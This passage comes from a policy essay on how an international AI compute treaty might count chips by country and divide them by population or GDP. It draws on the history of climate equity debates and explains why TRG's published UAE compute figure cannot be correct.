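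At the same time, Indians use a great deal of compute in other countries. Mint's *The great compute buildout* reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million users in India, around 10% of its global total. Whether their use counts for India depends on who is considered the user. The compute behind ChatGPT is American if the user is the developer that runs the model, but if the users are the people who ask the questions, India might be responsible for up to a tenth of the compute used to answer them, depending on how heavily Indians use it. For training runs, the developer is the obvious user, since the model may not have any customers yet. A treaty could use one definition for training and another for inference, but its members would then need to know how much of each data centre's time goes to each. Epoch AI's figures on chip users cover leading developers and are not broken down by country.

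### The same problem with carbon

Climate accounting involves a similar choice. Under the UN climate convention, governments report the emissions released in their own territory. If a Chinese mill makes steel for a British builder, the emissions count toward China's total. Consumption-based accounts, which researchers build from trade and production statistics, would assign them to Britain. Counting chips by host is like the territorial method, and counting them by user is like the consumption-based one.

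Counting by owner is closer to how companies report emissions. Under the standard that Xie and colleagues follow, a power plant at a data centre counts as a company's direct emissions only if the company owns or controls it. Xie and colleagues reported emissions by facility because they could not consistently establish ownership. Treaty inspectors might have to count chips by facility too, since a building is usually easier to find than the ultimate owner of its contents.

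A single calculation can also use different methods for different parts. Xie and colleagues assign a data centre's emissions to its location, but for many countries they also trace electricity across borders, so that imported power is counted with the emissions of the place that generated it. A compute treaty could similarly count chips by host country for inspections and collect separate information about foreign users.

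The comparison with carbon has limits. A shipment of steel passes through customs, and the emissions from making it have already occurred by the time anyone counts them. Rented compute crosses no physical border, and the same chips can serve a Chinese developer one month and a Brazilian bank the next. A consumption-based count of compute would therefore need continuous records from cloud companies, and trade statistics could not replace them. Territorial counts of carbon and compute do share a weakness, since importing steel lowers a country's reported emissions just as renting compute abroad would keep down its chip count.

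### An impossible figure for the UAE

Counting errors can be far larger than any dispute over attribution. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranked the UAE second with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, but listed only about 188,000 chips there, in eight clusters with 6.4 GW of power.

These figures can't all describe the same machines. Dividing 23.1 million H100-equivalents by 188,000 chips gives 123 per chip. Nvidia's B200, a leading chip in 2025, is worth about 2.5, according to ChinaTalk. Even if every chip in the UAE had been a B200, the total would have been 470,000 H100-equivalents, about one-fiftieth of TRG's figure. TRG's figure for the UAE is also about 1.5 times the world total in January 2026, which was around 15 million. Its figures for the top ten countries add up to about 79 million.

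The most likely cause is that TRG counted data centres that did not exist yet. It took 746 clusters from Epoch AI's dataset, which includes clusters planned for as late as 2030, according to a Federal Reserve chart. Pilz and colleagues, who built the original dataset, limited their trend analysis to 389 systems they were confident were operating. TRG's article doesn't mention removing planned sites.

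TRG's power figure supports the same explanation. At 6.4 GW, each of the UAE's supposed H100-equivalents would use about 280 watts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's actual stock in January 2026 needed more than 10 GW, which works out to around 670 watts each. The UAE's figure would make sense only if its chips were much more efficient than most of those then in use. The UAE's low count of 188,000 chips also fits this explanation, because a developer can announce the power of a future site long before choosing its chips. If the dataset had no chip numbers for those sites, they would have added to the UAE's compute but not to its chip count.

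A reader can test other rankings in the same way by dividing the H100-equivalents by the number of chips. If the result is higher than the speed of the best chip on sale at the time, the figures are suspect. The reader can also compare the country's total with the world total for the same date, and check whether the source separates operating sites from planned ones.

A figure can pass the first test and still be wrong. TRG's numbers for France and India both work out at about 2.4 H100-equivalents per chip, which is possible only if nearly every chip in both countries was about as fast as a B200, so these totals may also consist largely of planned sites. China's total of 400,000 H100-equivalents from 629,000 chips looks reasonable, at 0.6 per chip, but it is less than a quarter of the low end of ChinaTalk's range for April 2026. Growth and rented chips are unlikely to explain the whole gap.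 TRG gave India three times as much compute as China, and that order is probably backwards, because TRG included India's plans and missed much of China's existing compute.

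## Dividing by population

Once negotiators have counted a country's compute, they can easily divide it by the population, but justifying the division is harder. The most developed argument for it comes from climate politics, where campaigners and governments have claimed since about 1990 that every person has an equal right to use the atmosphere. This argument depends on features of the atmosphere that chips mostly lack, although a treaty could give chips some of these features by limiting the world's total compute.

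### Equal shares of the atmosphere

In 1990, the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, ranked countries by their contribution to global warming and placed Brazil, China and India among the top five. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment, a research and campaign group in Delhi, replied in 1991 with *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. Natural sinks, mainly oceans and forests, absorb part of what people emit, and the institute had credited this absorption to countries in proportion to their emissions. Agarwal and Narain objected to this method, which gave the biggest polluters the most credit, and shared out the credits by population instead.

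Suppose the world emits 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year and the sinks absorb 5 billion. A rich country has 5% of the people and emits 2.5 billion tonnes, a quarter of the total. The institute's method credits it with a quarter of the absorption, which leaves net emissions of 1.25 billion tonnes, while Agarwal and Narain's method credits it with 5%, which leaves 2.25 billion. A poor country with 16% of the people emits 0.6 billion tonnes. Its credit is 0.3 billion tonnes under the institute's method and 0.8 billion, more than it emits, under Agarwal and Narain's. According to India Environment Portal's *Debate renewed on blame for global warming*, a review that criticises their method, Agarwal and Narain concluded that India could double its carbon dioxide emissions without threatening the climate.

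The argument for equal shares of emissions has three premises: the atmosphere can absorb only a limited amount, nobody owned that capacity beforehand, and all people have equal moral claims to it. The conclusion is that everyone should get the same amount, which Sinden (2010), an American law professor, calls unremarkable for anyone who considers the question seriously.

The premise about ownership is open to question because forests and soils, which lie inside countries, also absorb carbon. *Must a Just Distribution of Emissions Shares Respect Territorial Claims* (Mathie, 2022) examines whether a country with large forests could claim a larger share of emissions for that reason.

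Equal shares also require a total to divide, and the Centre for Science and Environment's *Equity Primer* offers two methods for setting it. The simpler is to divide what the global sinks absorb, which at 1990 population levels came to 0.38 tonnes of carbon per person, or about 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The centre concedes that many developing countries have already passed this level and that industrial countries would find it impossible to come down to it. The other method is to choose a safe concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and calculate the total from that.

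### Contraction and convergence

Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a British campaign group, proposed "contraction and convergence", a gradual route to equal shares per person. World emissions would fall to a safe level, and each country's share of emissions would move toward its share of world population, matching it by an agreed year. In a submission on climate policy, the institute described the choice as equal rights per person or unequal rights by income. It objected to damage estimates in dollars, which put a lower value on harm to people in poor countries.

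*Convergence formula*, a help page for an interactive climate model, describes the scheme as a possible framework for allocating tradeable quotas. In its simplest version, a country's allowance in a given year is:

allowance = world total × [(1 − w) × starting share of emissions + w × share of population]

The weight w rises steadily from 0 in the first year to 1 in the convergence year. In a hypothetical world of two countries with a billion people between them, the rich country has 20% of the people and 60% of the emissions, and total emissions fall from 5 billion tonnes to 2 billion over 40 years.

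| Year | w | World total (billion tonnes) | Rich country's share | Rich country, tonnes per person | Poor country, tonnes per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 60% | 15.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 40% | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| 40 | 1 | 2.0 | 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The poor country's allowance rises slightly before it falls, while the rich country has to cut from the start. Moving the convergence year from year 40 to year 20 would halve the rich country's allowance in year 20, from 7 tonnes per person to 3.5. Two governments could therefore both accept equal shares in principle and still disagree over billions of tonnes because they want different convergence years.

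*C&C in Garnaut Report*, an extract from Australia's Garnaut Climate Change Review, notes that India promoted the per-person approach and that official advisers in Germany and the United Kingdom discussed it favourably.

### India's pledge

In *Intervention by Prime Minister Dr Manmohan Singh at Major Economics Meeting* (Singh, 2008), the Indian prime minister said that India's emissions per person would not exceed those of developed countries, even as its economy grew. Singh first made this promise in June 2007, at the G8 summit in Heiligendamm, Germany. The Hindu reported that he later based it on every citizen's "equal entitlement of the global atmospheric space".

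Singh's special envoy, Shyam Saran, explained the reasoning behind the pledge to business leaders in Mumbai in April 2008. Rich countries complained that India would accept no limit on its emissions, and the pledge was a limit. The faster those countries cut their own emissions, the lower India's limit would fall. Saran expected emissions per person to converge worldwide in the long term.

However, the ceiling was far above India's own emissions. Saran put these at about 1.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person, compared with more than 20 in the United States. Even if the average for developed countries had been only half the American figure, India could have increased its emissions per person about ninefold before reaching it. Pasricha, reporting for Voice of America in February 2008, wrote that the pledge essentially meant India would not commit to reducing emissions.

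A similar pledge about compute would be even less restrictive. Population shares in the World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of a 2025 report on digital development, imply that high-income countries have about 18% of the world's people, roughly the same as India. If India promised to keep its compute per person below their average, it could build about as much as all of them combined. The pledge might be fair, but many years would pass before it limited India's AI development.

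### Objections and replies

Posner and Sunstein (2009), in *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?*, argue that giving every country the same number of emissions permits per person does a poor job of balancing welfare, fairness and feasibility. A rich country gets as many permits per person as a poor one, and the permits go to governments, which may not pass on the benefits. If the aim is to help the poor, a treaty could instead openly give more to poor countries. They also warn that insisting on equal shares might make a climate treaty impossible.

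Equal shares could be fair even if they are infeasible, since a country can refuse to pay a debt it owes. But the warning about feasibility matters to anyone who wants a treaty, which would achieve little without the largest emitters. A defender can also present equal shares as a workable second-best way to help the poor. Governments already have population figures, and most poor countries emit less than an equal share, so trading would generally move money to them.

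In *Just Emissions*, Caney (2012) objects to equal per-person emission permits on egalitarian grounds. Egalitarians usually want everyone's total package of goods to be equal, which doesn't require equal amounts of each good. Someone with fewer emission permits can have more of something else. Caney uses the term "Method of Isolation" for giving one good its own principle of fairness without regard to poverty, trade or health, and finds no argument that justifies this for emissions.

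Caney argues that treating the atmosphere as a commons does not justify equal emissions permits, because it is only one commons among many, including seabed minerals, fish stocks, satellite orbits and the radio spectrum. Anyone who thinks people should share commons equally should want an equal share of their combined value. Needs do not justify equal permits either. People in cold places need more heating, and some people need electricity for medical equipment. Even people with identical energy needs will need to emit different amounts of carbon if only one of them has access to solar power.

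One reply is that societies do sometimes treat one good separately from others. Caney discusses the economist James Tobin's defence of "specific egalitarianism", the view that some goods should be distributed equally whatever people's incomes, but doubts that emissions belong among them. A more practical reply is that negotiators usually deal with one subject at a time, and a rule for emissions can make the world fairer even if nobody is negotiating over the distribution of all goods together.

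Compute illustrates Caney's point. SEforALL's *Three Numbers That Define AI's Energy Decade* reports that 666 million people lack electricity, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa. An equal share of the world's chips would be worth less to them than a power line, unless they could sell the chips.

Another common objection is that equal shares reward population growth. The review of Agarwal and Narain's work objects that developing countries' permitted quotas would keep rising with their populations, and that population has nothing to do with natural sinks. The usual answer is to base allowances on population in a fixed year. If a country had 100 million people in that year and later grows to 150 million, its allowance stays the same and each resident's share falls by a third. This removes any reward for growth, but it also leaves people born after the base year out of the count, which is hard to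 reconcile with equal claims.

The objection is weaker for compute because compute grows much faster than population. A country whose population rises by 2.5% a year would take 28 years to double its allowance, while quarterly sales of computing power double in nine months.

Historical responsibility is a rival principle to equal shares, though its supporters often combine the two. Saran called it "the polluter pays". By his figures, the United States emitted 30% of the carbon dioxide released from 1850 to 2000, the 25 countries that made up the EU from 2004 to 2006 emitted 27.2%, China 7.3% and India 2%. Caney cites an estimate that humanity has an even chance of avoiding dangerous warming if it emits no more than a trillion tonnes of carbon between 1750 and 2500, and that it has already emitted about half of that.

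Under Saran's percentages, a country's allowance could depend heavily on whether past use counts. The United States, with 4% of the world's people, would be entitled to 40 billion tonnes over the whole period, but it has already used about 150 billion. India, with 18%, would be entitled to 180 billion and has used about 10 billion. If negotiators ignored past use and divided only the remaining half, the United States would get another 20 billion tonnes and India only 90 billion.

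Supporters of equal shares disagree about the method. Caney notes that the philosopher Steve Vanderheiden thinks counting past emissions would be unjust, while others would give historically high emitters smaller shares in the future. Contraction and convergence gives high emitters larger shares at first, because it starts from what each country already emits.

### Why chips are different

The supply of chips is limited at any moment, and a company that buys most of a factory's output makes others wait. But manufacturers can build more factories, and have been doing so quickly, whereas nobody can enlarge the atmosphere. If Americans buy a million chips this year, that does not permanently reduce the number that Indians can own.

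The premise that nobody owned the resource beforehand is more clearly false, because companies designed and made the chips and buyers paid for them. A defender of equal shares could reply that AI also draws on a common inheritance, including centuries of science and training data written by people around the world. That might justify a claim to some of the industry's profits, but it would not entitle each person to the same number of chips, just as the shared history of metallurgy does not entitle everyone to the same amount of steel.

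The premise that people have equal moral claims applies to compute, but it does not by itself imply that everyone should have the same amount, because people's interests can count equally even when their computing power differs.

A better analogue of the carbon budget might be a limit on how much dangerous AI development the world can tolerate. If one country used most of that limit, the others would have less room. However, danger does not add up like tonnes of carbon, because it depends on how developers use the chips as well as on how many there are. There is also no estimate for AI risk comparable to scientists' estimates of the carbon budget.

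Historical responsibility also works differently for chips, because they become obsolete within years, whereas carbon dioxide emitted in 1900 still warms the planet. If sales of computing power had always grown 2.5-fold a year, the latest year would account for 60% of all computing power ever sold. A country's historical share of chips would therefore usually be close to its recent share. Past training runs can still matter because models and expertise outlast the hardware, but dividing by population does not capture that either.

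### Equal shares under a ceiling

A treaty could create a fixed budget by capping the world's total compute. Countries would then need permits to operate chips, and the permits would be scarce. Nobody would have owned the permits before the treaty created them. All three premises would hold for the permits, though the chips would still belong to whoever bought them.

Suppose a treaty froze the world total at 50 million H100-equivalents and divided permits for them among countries by population. The United States has received about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, according to Epoch AI, so assume it has 36 million. It would get permits for 2 million, and India would get permits for 9 million. American companies would have to switch off nearly all their compute or buy permits for the other 34 million. At a hypothetical $1,000 a year each, those permits would cost $34 billion a year,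 about eleven times the $3 billion fund that António Guterres proposed for developing countries.

Gradual convergence would soften this. Halfway to the convergence year, the American share would be 38%, or 19 million. Even so, Posner and Sunstein's warning might apply more strongly to compute than to carbon, because American companies hold most of the chips and would face very large bills under any rapid move to equal shares.

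The obvious alternative is to give countries permits for what they already have. Saran rejected this for carbon, likening it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons: "I get to keep what I have because I got here first." Governments that now warn against gatekeeping in AI would probably make the same objection to a freeze on compute.

Tradeable permits would separate a country's entitlement to compute from how much it uses, as Caney notes for emissions. India could lease its permits to American companies, and the chips could stay in Virginia. Equal per-person shares would then mainly transfer money. If a treaty banned trading, equal shares would spread chips across many more countries, which could make inspections harder.

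Existing proposals do not create such a budget. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits the size of each training run but sets no total for countries to share. Without a ceiling, the case for equal shares largely disappears, but a case for some minimum remains. Caney accepts that other goods cannot make up for too little food or sleep. If people without AI cannot study, farm or get medical care as well as others, they may have a claim to enough compute for those purposes. How much they need would depend on what they use it for and how efficiently, so an equal share of the world's stock would be a poor guide.

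### How unequal compute is per person

The World Bank reports that the United States has 200 times as many "secure internet servers" per person as typical middle-income countries, and 20,000 times as many as low-income ones. These figures appear under a heading about AI chips, but the underlying indicator counts the security certificates that a survey finds on websites, so it is weak evidence of who has AI hardware.

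China shows how misleading the indicator can be. It has 17% of the world's people but only 1% of the secure servers. The United States has 50% of the servers, so the gap per person is about 200-fold. On Epoch AI's estimates of AI compute, the gap is about 30-fold.

Electricity use is a somewhat better guide. *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts data-centre consumption in 2024 at about 540 kilowatt-hours per person in the United States and less than 1 in Africa. By 2030, the IEA expects the American figure to exceed 1,200 and the African one to be just under 2. Consumption varies widely within Africa, and the IEA expects South Africa to exceed 25 kilowatt-hours per person by 2030, more than 15 times the continent's average.

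The IEA figures cover all data centres, including those that run email and banking, and they are already dated. According to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, total demand grew by 17% that year, and demand from AI-focused sites grew faster. The gap between the United States and China is also much smaller when measured by data-centre electricity. According to the IEA, the United States used 45% of the world's total in 2024 and China used 25%, so the United States used about seven times as much per person.

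The World Bank's data on co-location centres, where companies rent space for their own machines, allow another comparison.

| What is counted | United States compared with China, per person | United States compared with the poorest places, per person |
|---|---|---|
| Secure internet servers, 2024 (World Bank) | about 200 times | 20,000 times (low-income countries) |
| Co-location capacity, 2025 (World Bank) | more than 20 times | more than 800 times (low-income countries) |
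| Data-centre electricity, 2024 (IEA) | about 7 times | more than 500 times (Africa) |

Every measure shows a very large gap between the United States and the poorest countries. For China, the choice of indicator changes the result by a factor of nearly 30. If a treaty used secure servers as a proxy for AI compute, China would appear almost as deprived as countries with hardly any chips.

These figures record where machines are, but people can also use machines abroad. Trade does not appear to close the gap, although the World Bank describes compute as highly tradable. High-income countries received about 84% of American cloud exports in 2023, lower-middle-income countries received 2%, and the share of low-income countries rounds to zero. The World Bank thinks such trade statistics may miss a great deal, but nothing in them suggests that the poorest countries make up for their lack of machines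 by renting compute abroad.

### Residents or citizens

A per-person rule also has to specify whom to count. Choosing residents or citizens makes little difference for most countries, but in the UAE, dividing by citizens gives a figure about eleven times higher, because only roughly 1 million of its around 11 million residents are citizens. In Singapore, some 3.7 million of about 6.1 million people are citizens.

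If each country had 100,000 H100-equivalents, the figures would be:

| Head count | UAE, per million people | Singapore, per million people | Which is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone living there | 9,100 | 16,400 | Singapore, 1.8 times |
| Citizens only | 100,000 | 27,000 | UAE, 3.7 times |

The UAE would prefer a treaty to count residents rather than citizens, whether the treaty imposed duties or distributed access, because the larger head count lowers its compute per person. If a treaty capped world compute and allotted permits by population, counting residents would also give the UAE about eleven times as many permits.

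The argument for equal shares also favours counting residents. If the basic claims belong to individuals, an Indian builder in Dubai counts as much as an Emirati. A citizen count would include that builder in India's total, crediting the share to a country where the builder does not live. About 4 million Indians live in the UAE, and adding them all to India's head count would raise it by only about 0.3%.

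The case for counting only citizens is that many foreign workers cannot vote or settle permanently, so a government could receive emission permits for them and spend the proceeds on its own nationals. Caney distinguishes theories in which individuals hold the basic right to emit from those in which states do. If states hold the right, a country might reasonably count only its members, but if individuals hold it, the remedy would be to require that foreign workers benefit rather than to exclude them from the count.

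A treaty would also need to define "resident". Singapore's official "resident population" counts citizens and permanent residents, about 4.2 million people, but not the roughly 1.9 million foreigners who live there on work and other passes. UN population estimates include people regardless of their legal status. If a treaty left "residents" undefined, Singapore could have two population figures, one almost 50% larger than the other.

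Migration also complicates the use of a fixed base year for population. The UAE had about 2 million inhabitants in 1990, so using that figure would make its compute per person look more than five times as high as using its current population. Delegates who chose an old base year to avoid rewarding high birth rates would also, perhaps unintentionally, penalise countries that had since taken in many foreign workers.

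## Dividing by GDP

Dividing compute by GDP instead of population narrows the gaps between rich and poor countries. Governments have long used a similar ratio, emissions per unit of GDP.

A treaty could also use GDP to judge how much a country can afford to pay. Economic growth would then raise a country's duties, whereas it lowers them under a treaty that divides compute by GDP. If a country's GDP rises by 10% and it installs no new chips, its ability to pay rises by 10% but its compute per unit of GDP falls by 9%.

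### How much of the gap is income

Compute per person is compute per unit of GDP multiplied by income per person:

C/P = (C/G) × (G/P)

The United States and India show how much income per person can affect the comparison. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute and India 1.6%, a ratio of 45, according to an October 2026 explainer by ABP Live, a Hindi-language news site. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) puts American GDP at about $30.5–30.8 trillion in 2025. India's was about $4 trillion, and India has just over four times as many people. The United States therefore has about 190 times as much compute per person but roughly 6 times as much per unit of GDP, because its income per person is about 32 times India's.

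The case for dividing by GDP is that a larger economy has more banks, factories and hospitals that can use AI, just as it uses more electricity. Supporters of equal shares per person would object that being rich doesn't give Americans a stronger claim to chips. If a treaty froze world compute at 50 million H100-equivalents and allotted permits by GDP, the United States would get about 13 million and India about 1.7 million. If it allotted them by population, the United States would get about 2 million and India about 9 million.

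The identity also means that multiplying a country's compute per unit of GDP by its GDP per person gives compute per person, because GDP cancels out. A formula that multiplies the two to reflect both the weight of AI in the economy and the ability to pay is therefore equivalent to using compute per person.

Dividing by GDP can greatly narrow the gap between countries' AI investment. *India 8th among 11 countries in investment in AI* (Das Gupta, 2026) reports a World Economic Forum ranking that divides each country's total AI investment from 2010 to 2024 by its 2024 GDP. The United States came first with 3.4–5.1% of GDP, just ahead of Singapore with 3.1–4.6%, although Singapore's economy is about one-fiftieth the size. China had 1.7–2.6% and India 1.2–1.8%. The American percentage is less than three times India's, but the United States invested more than 20 times as much money in total and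 around 90 times as much per person. The figures include spending on AI models as well as hardware and data centres, so they are only a rough guide to compute.

Dividing by GDP can also disadvantage a poor country by making its compute look large. Suppose a foreign company installs 20,000 H100-equivalents in a country with 20 million people and an income of $2,000 each. The country then has 1,000 H100-equivalents per million people, the same as Orria, the populous invented country, and a twentieth as many as rich Tellan. But its GDP is only $40 billion, so it has 500 per billion dollars, twice Tellan's figure and five times Orria's. The data centre's earnings would barely lower that figure. If every chip earned $2 an hour around the clock, the site would bring in about $350 million a year, less than 1% of GDP.

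India could move some way in this direction. The Boston Consulting Group expects its data-centre capacity to grow from 1.5 GW in 2025 to 6–8 GW by 2030, according to Mint. If GDP grows by about 6% a year, capacity per unit of GDP will triple or quadruple. Compute per unit of GDP would probably rise faster, since newer chips do more computation per watt. Much of the new capacity may serve foreign customers.

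### Emissions per unit of GDP

In February 2002, a year after rejecting the Kyoto Protocol's limits on total emissions, President George W. Bush announced a target for greenhouse gas intensity, the ratio of emissions to economic output. The goal was to cut American intensity by 18% in ten years, from 183 to 151 metric tons per million dollars of GDP, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2002). The White House argued that Kyoto would have put millions of Americans out of work, whereas economic growth would pay for cleaner technology.

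Total emissions could still rise by 12% under this target, according to C2ES, an American climate think tank. That implies an economy about 37% larger, since 1.37 × 0.82 = 1.12. American emissions intensity had generally been falling for at least 50 years, and GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, noted in 2003 that the government already expected a further 14% fall. The new policy therefore added only four percentage points to the expected fall, and GAO found no specific basis for that number. With the same economic growth, emissions would have risen by about 17% without the policy.

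The White House called the goal comparable to the average progress that Kyoto required, but a Dutch study, *An evaluation of the level of ambition and implications of the Bush Climate Change Initiative*, called it "modest at best" and well short of what the EU, Japan and Canada had taken on. The target did not require emissions to fall, though American emissions were lower in 2012 than in 2002, after a deep recession and a shift from coal to gas.

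China and India had a more sympathetic reason for adopting intensity targets. They were poor and growing quickly, and could not predict how quickly. Suppose a government expects its economy to grow by 5% a year for ten years and promises that emissions will rise by no more than 30% over that period. Emissions per unit of GDP then have to fall by 20%. If growth turns out to be 7% a year, they have to fall by 34%, and the government may have to choose between the promise and the growth. If it had promised a 20% cut in intensity instead, emissions could rise by 57%. When growth is slow, the intensity target is the stricter of the two. With growth of only 2% a year, the government would have to reduce total emissions slightly to meet it, but could meet the limit on total emissions without reducing intensity at all.

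In its first pledge under the Paris Agreement, China promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 60–65% between 2005 and 2030. It later raised the target to more than 65%. By the end of 2020, the ratio was 48.4% below its 2005 level, according to Carbon Brief, a climate news site. But China's total greenhouse gas emissions rose by 85% from 2005 to 2024, according to the Center for Global Sustainability at the University of Maryland. The two figures cover slightly different gases and years, but they show that a country's emissions per unit of GDP can fall substantially while its total emissions rise.

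In September 2025, Xi Jinping announced China's first absolute target, a cut in greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. In Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025), Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute called it "a big psychological jump" after decades of targets that only slowed the rise. The timing makes sense because a limit on total emissions is easier to accept once they have stopped growing, as China's may have. Intensity remains China's main measure until 2030. China has not said when the peak occurs or how high it is, so the think tank E3G fears that local authorities will feel free to emit more until 2030.

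India still sets targets for emissions intensity. In 2015, it promised to cut emissions per unit of GDP by 33–35% from their 2005 level, and it later raised this to 45% by 2030, according to a table in Down To Earth's *India unveils new UN climate target*. Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31 next month, what has India committed to* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved a 47% cut by 2035 in March 2026, and that this was still India's latest pledge in October.

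The step from 45% to 47% is small for a fast-growing economy. Chandrasekhar (2026), in another Carbon Brief *Q&A*, cites a forecast that India's GDP will grow by an average of 6.1% a year until 2035. If India exactly met both targets, intensity would fall by less than 4% between 2030 and 2035 while GDP grew by 34%, so emissions could rise by about 30%. The research group Climate Action Tracker says the new target won't bring any real reductions. Some Indian experts reply that the country is doing more than its share, given how little it has emitted in the past. Under the Paris Agreement, only developed countries are expected to set absolute targets, and others are encouraged to move toward them over time.

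### When compute outgrows the economy

Total compute can rise while compute per unit of GDP falls, but only if compute grows more slowly than GDP. Compute is now growing far faster than GDP. Quarterly additions still grow about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The example assumes that Orria's compute stock grows at the current pace while its GDP grows by 6% a year. The last two columns show what would happen if compute growth fell to 4%.

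| Year | GDP | Compute, growing 2.5-fold a year | Per billion dollars | Compute, growing 4% a year | Per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.0 trillion | 500,000 | 100 | 500,000 | 100 |
| 1 | $5.3 trillion | 1,250,000 | 236 | 520,000 | 98 |
| 2 | $5.6 trillion | 3,125,000 | 556 | 541,000 | 96 |
| 3 | $6.0 trillion | 7,812,500 | 1,312 | 562,000 | 94 |

If compute grows slowly, it behaves like Chinese emissions before 2025, and Orria adds 62,000 H100-equivalents while its compute per unit of GDP falls every year. If compute grows fast, the total rises nearly 16-fold in three years and the ratio 13-fold, so economic growth offsets very little of the increase. Orria would then exceed a treaty ceiling of 200 H100-equivalents per billion dollars of GDP within ten months. The American target of 2002 was lenient because emissions per unit of GDP were already falling without it, but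 a fixed ceiling on compute per unit of GDP would be strict, at least until the building boom ends.

Drafters might therefore prefer a moving benchmark, such as the world average, but this would not limit total compute. If every country's compute grew 2.5-fold a year and their economies grew at similar rates, none would move relative to the average, and the world's stock would grow about 16-fold in three years without adding to anyone's duties. This is an old objection to intensity targets, but it is more serious for a treaty meant to limit danger.

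AI could also raise GDP itself. If it raised Orria's growth to 20% a year, the same chips would amount to about 900 H100-equivalents per billion dollars of GDP after three years, instead of 1,312. A country that used AI unusually well would therefore score lower on this measure than one that wasted it, although its systems might be more capable and so more dangerous.

A low ratio to GDP is also harder to interpret for compute than for carbon. Lower emissions per unit of GDP mean that an economy does less damage for what it produces, which almost everyone wants. But low compute per unit of GDP may mean that a country uses its chips efficiently, rents chips abroad or can't afford any. A treaty would need some other reason to treat a low figure as good behaviour.

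### Which GDP figure

The American, Chinese and Indian pledges compared each country with its own past, so each government could calculate its progress in its own currency, adjusted for inflation. A treaty that assigned duties by compute per unit of GDP would have to compare countries with one another, so the result would depend on how it converted their currencies.

India's GDP is about $4 trillion at market exchange rates. Adjusting for purchasing-power parity (PPP) roughly quadruples that figure, because things like haircuts and rent cost much less in India than in the United States. American GDP doesn't change, because PPP uses American prices as the standard.

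| India's GDP | US lead in compute per unit of GDP | US lead in income per person | US lead in compute per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rates | 6 times | 32 times | 190 times |
| PPP | 24 times | 8 times | 190 times |

Measuring GDP at PPP instead of market rates makes India's compute look much smaller relative to its economy, and makes India look much better able to pay. An Indian negotiator who wanted light duties would therefore ask for PPP when the treaty divides compute by GDP, and for market rates when it sets contributions by income. The choice does not affect compute per person.

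There are reasonable arguments for each conversion. Market rates better reflect the cost of Nvidia chips, which Indian companies buy at world prices, and of dues to an international fund, which India would pay in foreign currency. PPP better reflects the real size of the economy and the cost of local inspectors. Market rates also fluctuate. If the rupee lost 10% of its value against the dollar and nothing else changed, India's compute per dollar of GDP would rise by 11%.

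A treaty would also have to choose between GDP and gross national income. GDP covers everything produced inside a country, including the profits of foreign companies there. National income leaves out what goes to foreign owners and adds what residents earn abroad. Suppose $60 billion of Tellan's $400 billion GDP goes to foreign owners and its residents earn nothing abroad. Its national income is then $340 billion, and it has 294 H100-equivalents per billion dollars of national income, compared with 250 per billion dollars of GDP. GDP suits a count of chips by host country, since both follow territory, while national income suits a count by owner. Mixing them can mislead, because a small country full of foreign-owned data centres would look especially compute-heavy if a treaty counted all the chips on its soil but divided by national income, which excludes the profits going to the foreign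 owners.

Compute per unit of GDP also shifts with the price of oil in countries that export it. When the price collapsed, the UAE's GDP in current dollars fell by about a tenth between 2014 and 2015, although the country produced more than the year before. A similar fall today would raise its compute per unit of GDP by about 11%, and an oil boom would lower it. A treaty could reduce these swings by averaging GDP over several years, as the UN does with national income when it divides up its budget, but the average would lag behind a lasting change. In the Gulf, a single event could also affect both compute and GDP. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt investment in AI there.

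Statistical revisions can matter more than any of these swings. Nigeria's official GDP estimate rose by 89% in 2014, when its statisticians updated their methods and began to count industries such as telecoms and film properly. A revision that large would nearly halve a country's measured compute per unit of GDP.

### Comparing a country with what its income predicts

Another way to allow for income is to estimate how much AI countries at each income level usually have, then measure how far each country is above or below that. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, makes this comparison for AI use. Adoption rises with GDP per person, and most high-income countries have adoption rates between 25% and 45%. Singapore, at 61%, and the UAE are well above what their incomes predict, while the United States and Denmark are below. The report's text puts the UAE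 above 54%, but its chart shows 64.0% for the second half of 2025. By March 2026, the rates were 70.1% for the UAE and 63.4% for Singapore, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

These figures measure AI use, not compute. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product during the period, starting with anonymised data from its own products and adjusting for differences in devices, internet access and population. Someone who asks a chatbot one question counts as much as an engineer who runs AI agents all day, and the chips that process their requests may be in another country. The United States has most of the world's compute but ranked only 24th, with 28.3% of people using AI, so a treaty that used adoption as a proxy for compute would badly underestimate the largest holder.

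The method could work with chips, but the outcome would depend on the curve. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra and colleagues, 2025), which explains Microsoft's method, fits a log-linear trend to adoption, in which each doubling of income adds the same number of percentage points. Compute per person has no upper limit of 100%, so a more natural curve would be:

expected C/P = k × (G/P)^b

Here k is a constant, and b determines how steeply compute rises with income. If b is 1, a country with twice the income should have twice the compute per person. Ranking countries by how far they exceed the prediction then gives the same order as ranking them by compute per unit of GDP. Dividing by GDP is therefore a special case of this method that assumes compute rises in proportion to income.

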